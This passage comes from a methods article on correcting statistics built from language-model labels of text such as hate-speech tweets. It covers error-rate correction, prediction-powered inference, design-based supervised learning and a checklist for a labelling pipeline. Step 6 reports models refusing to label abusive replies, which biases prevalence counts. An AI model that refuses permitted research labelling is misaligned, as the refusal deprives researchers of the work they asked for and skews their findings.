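Mistral labelled 75.2% of Kotte's tweets as hate speech. It missed 5.1% of the tweets that humans had labelled as hate speech (FBR = 0.051) and wrongly flagged 60.4% of the rest (FAR = 0.604). Correcting for both error rates gives (0.752 − 0.604) ÷ (1 − 0.051 − 0.604), or about 43%, which matches the share in the human labels.

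This example is much easier than real use because the error rates come from the same 500 tweets as the 75.2%. People had already labelled all of those tweets, so the formula only recovers a known number. In practice, she would estimate the rates from a small sample and apply them to tweets that nobody had labelled.

With 200 human-labelled tweets, about 114 would be harmless, and her estimate of the FAR would typically be off by about 5 points. Dividing by 0.345 magnifies the error. If she estimated the FAR at 0.55, the corrected prevalence would be 51%, and at 0.65 it would be 34%. Once the uncertainty in the FBR is included, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Counting the hateful tweets among the 200 would give a margin of about 7 points, so she would do better without Mistral's labels.

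The formula can give impossible answers. If Mistral labelled 55% of another collection as hateful, the corrected prevalence would be −16%, a sign that the error rates differed between the two collections. To compare groups, she would also need the error rates for each group.

### Using a random human-labelled sample

Newer methods make better use of the same human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average over all the texts and subtract its average error on the human-labelled sample:

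estimate = average model label on all texts − average of (model label − human label) on the sample

If Mistral labels 75.2% of a large collection hateful and overcounts by 32.2 points on the sample, the estimate is 43%. There is no division, so nothing magnifies the uncertainty. The margin of error for a 95% interval is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − human label) ÷ n + variance of model label ÷ N)

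Here n is the size of the human-labelled sample and N is the number of other texts. When N is large, the second term is close to zero, and the margin depends on how much the model's errors vary from text to text. An error that was the same for every text would not widen the margin.

With 200 human labels, Mistral's error rates give a margin of about 7.1 points, slightly wider than the 6.9 from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a setting that gives the model's labels less weight when they are poor. By a rough calculation, the best weight for Mistral is a little under half, which would reduce the margin to about 6.3 points. A model with an FBR and a FAR of 0.05 would reduce it to about 3.1 points, as if people had labelled almost 1,000 tweets instead of 200.

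Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on problems such as classifying galaxies and measuring deforestation, where it needed 15% to 60% fewer human labels to establish a finding. In every application, treating the predictions as correct gave an interval that missed the true value. None of the applications used a language model to label text, so the reduction in human labels may not carry over to that task.

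Egami and colleagues designed their method, design-based supervised learning, for regressions on labelled documents. People label a random sample, and a second, simpler model learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the document. The researcher then replaces every label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the second model's prediction, Y is the human label (1 or 0), π is the probability that a document was sampled for human labeling, and R is 1 if the document was sampled and 0 if not. The researcher splits the documents into groups and, for each group, trains the second model only on human labels from the other groups, so that no document's own label influences its prediction.

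Suppose people label a random tenth of the tweets, so π is 0.1. The second model predicts 0.7 for a certain kind of tweet, but only 40% of those tweets are hateful. The corrected value is 0.7 for the nine-tenths that nobody labelled, and it averages 0.7 + 10 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.3 for the labelled tenth. The average over all of them is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−2.3) = 0.40, which matches the true rate even though the model predicted 0.7.

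A corrected value can be 3.7 or −6.3, so it can't be used to label a single tweet. Corrected values are useful only in averages and regressions.

Both methods work whatever caused the errors, so the political scientist doesn't have to find out whether caution, a vague codebook or an unfamiliar slogan led the model to miss opposition to abortion. She only has to measure the errors on a suitable sample. For design-based supervised learning, she must know each document's chance of selection, which must be above zero. She can't use this method if she picked interesting tweets by hand or if the tweets she wants to study arrive after the labelling is finished. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form requires the labelled and unlabelled texts to come from the same population. It also requires the model to be independent of the labelled sample, so she shouldn't use those texts to choose her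 prompt.

The correction's main drawback is that it requires human labour, and a poor model saves little of it. Egami and colleagues used 100 human labels and the language model Flan-UL2 to estimate how common various classes were in 17 datasets. On misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, and its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points. The correction removed that bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, the model was only 56.6% accurate. The correction removed a bias of almost 35 points, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

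### When the human labels are also wrong

These corrections move the estimate toward the human labels, including any mistakes in them. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 texts and two human coders who tended to make mistakes on the same hard items. With the coders' majority label as the gold label, design-based supervised learning underestimated a regression coefficient of 1 by at least 0.41, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value.

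The same labels gave almost the right prevalence, with an average error of less than one percentage point, so here too checking the total would not have revealed the problem.

Chew and Williams propose that an expert decide the right label for a random part of the human sample. The expert should review a larger share of the texts on which the coders disagree, but also some on which they agree, because two coders can make the same mistake. They suggest that people label 10% to 20% of all the texts and that the expert review 10% to 25% of those. For 5,000 tweets, the low end of both ranges means that people label 500 tweets and the expert reviews 50 of them.

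They also tested the method on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, using a separate panel of crowd workers to define the right answers. With the coders' labels, the estimate of one coefficient was off by about 0.33 from its true value of −1.42, and the correction reduced the error to about 0.01. The method depends on the expert being right. If the expert shares the coders' prejudice about a dialect, the corrected result will still contain that bias.

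### How the remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a human-labelled sample. They varied how they chose the texts for people to label, how they selected the model, and whether they analysed the human labels alone or combined them with the model's labels, with or without a correction. The corrections included design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, which has people focus on labelling texts that the model has probably mislabelled and adjusts the estimate accordingly.

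Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones and leaving the rest uncorrected still produced false differences in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to about 10%, and confidence-driven inference with 100 human labels reached the intended 5%. However, the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the corrections account for uncertainty in the labels, while the uncorrected analysis treats thousands of doubtful labels as facts.

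The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from analysing 1,000 human labels and discarding the model's. This may partly be because the datasets were small. In several tasks, 1,000 labels covered about half of the texts, which left little for the model to add. A researcher with a million tweets might gain more from a correction if the model is accurate. With very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels reduced the overall risk. Using the human sample to pick the best model lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

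### A procedure for a working pipeline

The following steps suit a researcher who has thousands of texts and wants to report a share or compare groups.

1. Draw a random sample for people to label and record each text's chance of selection. Two people should label it without seeing the model's answers, and an expert should review part of it. This detects a model that is wrong overall and a codebook that people can't apply consistently. Use separate human-labelled texts for choosing prompts, because a prompt that fits one sample unusually well will look better than it is.

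2. Calculate the FBR and FAR for every important class, and then for every group in the comparison. The rates by class reveal leniency, overcorrection and errors that cancel in the total, while the rates by group reveal false gaps. Kotte suggests 50 to 100 labelled items, which is enough to notice that a model flags 60% of harmless tweets. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the invented FARs of 0.10 and 0.25, she would need about 100 harmless tweets from each group.

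3. Run at least two models and two prompts, chosen in advance, and report all the results. This detects a finding that depends on one arbitrary choice. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three of Kotte's models undercounted opposition to abortion.

4. Record the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full system prompt. If a vendor won't disclose its system prompt, say so in the write-up. The record can't detect an error by itself, but without it nobody can trace a sudden change to a new model or an edited instruction.

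5. Leave the hypothesis and the purpose of the labels out of the prompt, and start a new conversation for each text. This guards against the shift in scores that a stated purpose caused in the experiments on earnings calls. If a tool requires a purpose, label the sample with and without it and compare the answers.

6. Count refusals, blank replies and invalid labels separately for each group, and have people label those texts or a random part of them. This detects missing data that isn't random. In an invented case, 200 of 1,000 replies are abusive and the model refuses 50 of the abusive ones. Even if it labels everything else correctly, dropping the refusals lowers the share of abuse from 20% to about 16%, and recording them as harmless lowers it to 15%.

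7. Label the same human-checked sample again after every update to the model, the prompt or the vendor's tool. This detects version drift before it appears in the results as a trend. If the error rates have changed, she needs to relabel the old texts as well as the new ones.

8. Apply a correction based on the human sample and report the result with and without it. A large difference between the two shows how much the conclusion depended on the model's errors. If the corrected interval is too wide to be useful, she needs more human labels or a better model.

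### When the checks cost too much

For a small collection, labeling by hand without a model may take the least work. At half a minute per tweet, one person could label 1,000 tweets in a little over eight hours and estimate the share of tweets in a category to within about 3 percentage points. Labeling all 5,000 would take about 42 hours. If 3 points is precise enough, a model adds work and risk for little benefit.

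Some uses need only part of the procedure. If she uses a model to find abusive replies and then reads them herself, false alarms take up her time but don't enter her results. She still needs to check a random sample of the replies the model labelled harmless, because she won't otherwise see the abuse it missed. A company that uses labels to send complaints to the right department can probably manage with a small test and a way for staff to correct mistakes, as long as nobody later uses those labels to report which customers complain most.

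The checks take much more work when a class is rare. If 1% of the tweets contain threats, a random sample of 500 will contain about five, far too few to estimate an FBR. She can oversample tweets that the model flags and use weights to correct for their chance of selection, but she must also sample the unflagged tweets to find threats the model missed. If this is too much work, she can publish the flagged tweets as examples but shouldn't estimate how common threats are.

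Statistical corrections can't help when the decision concerns one person. A platform that suspends accounts because of a model's labels may know the model's error rates precisely and still not know which suspensions are mistakes. It can find them only by having someone read the posts.
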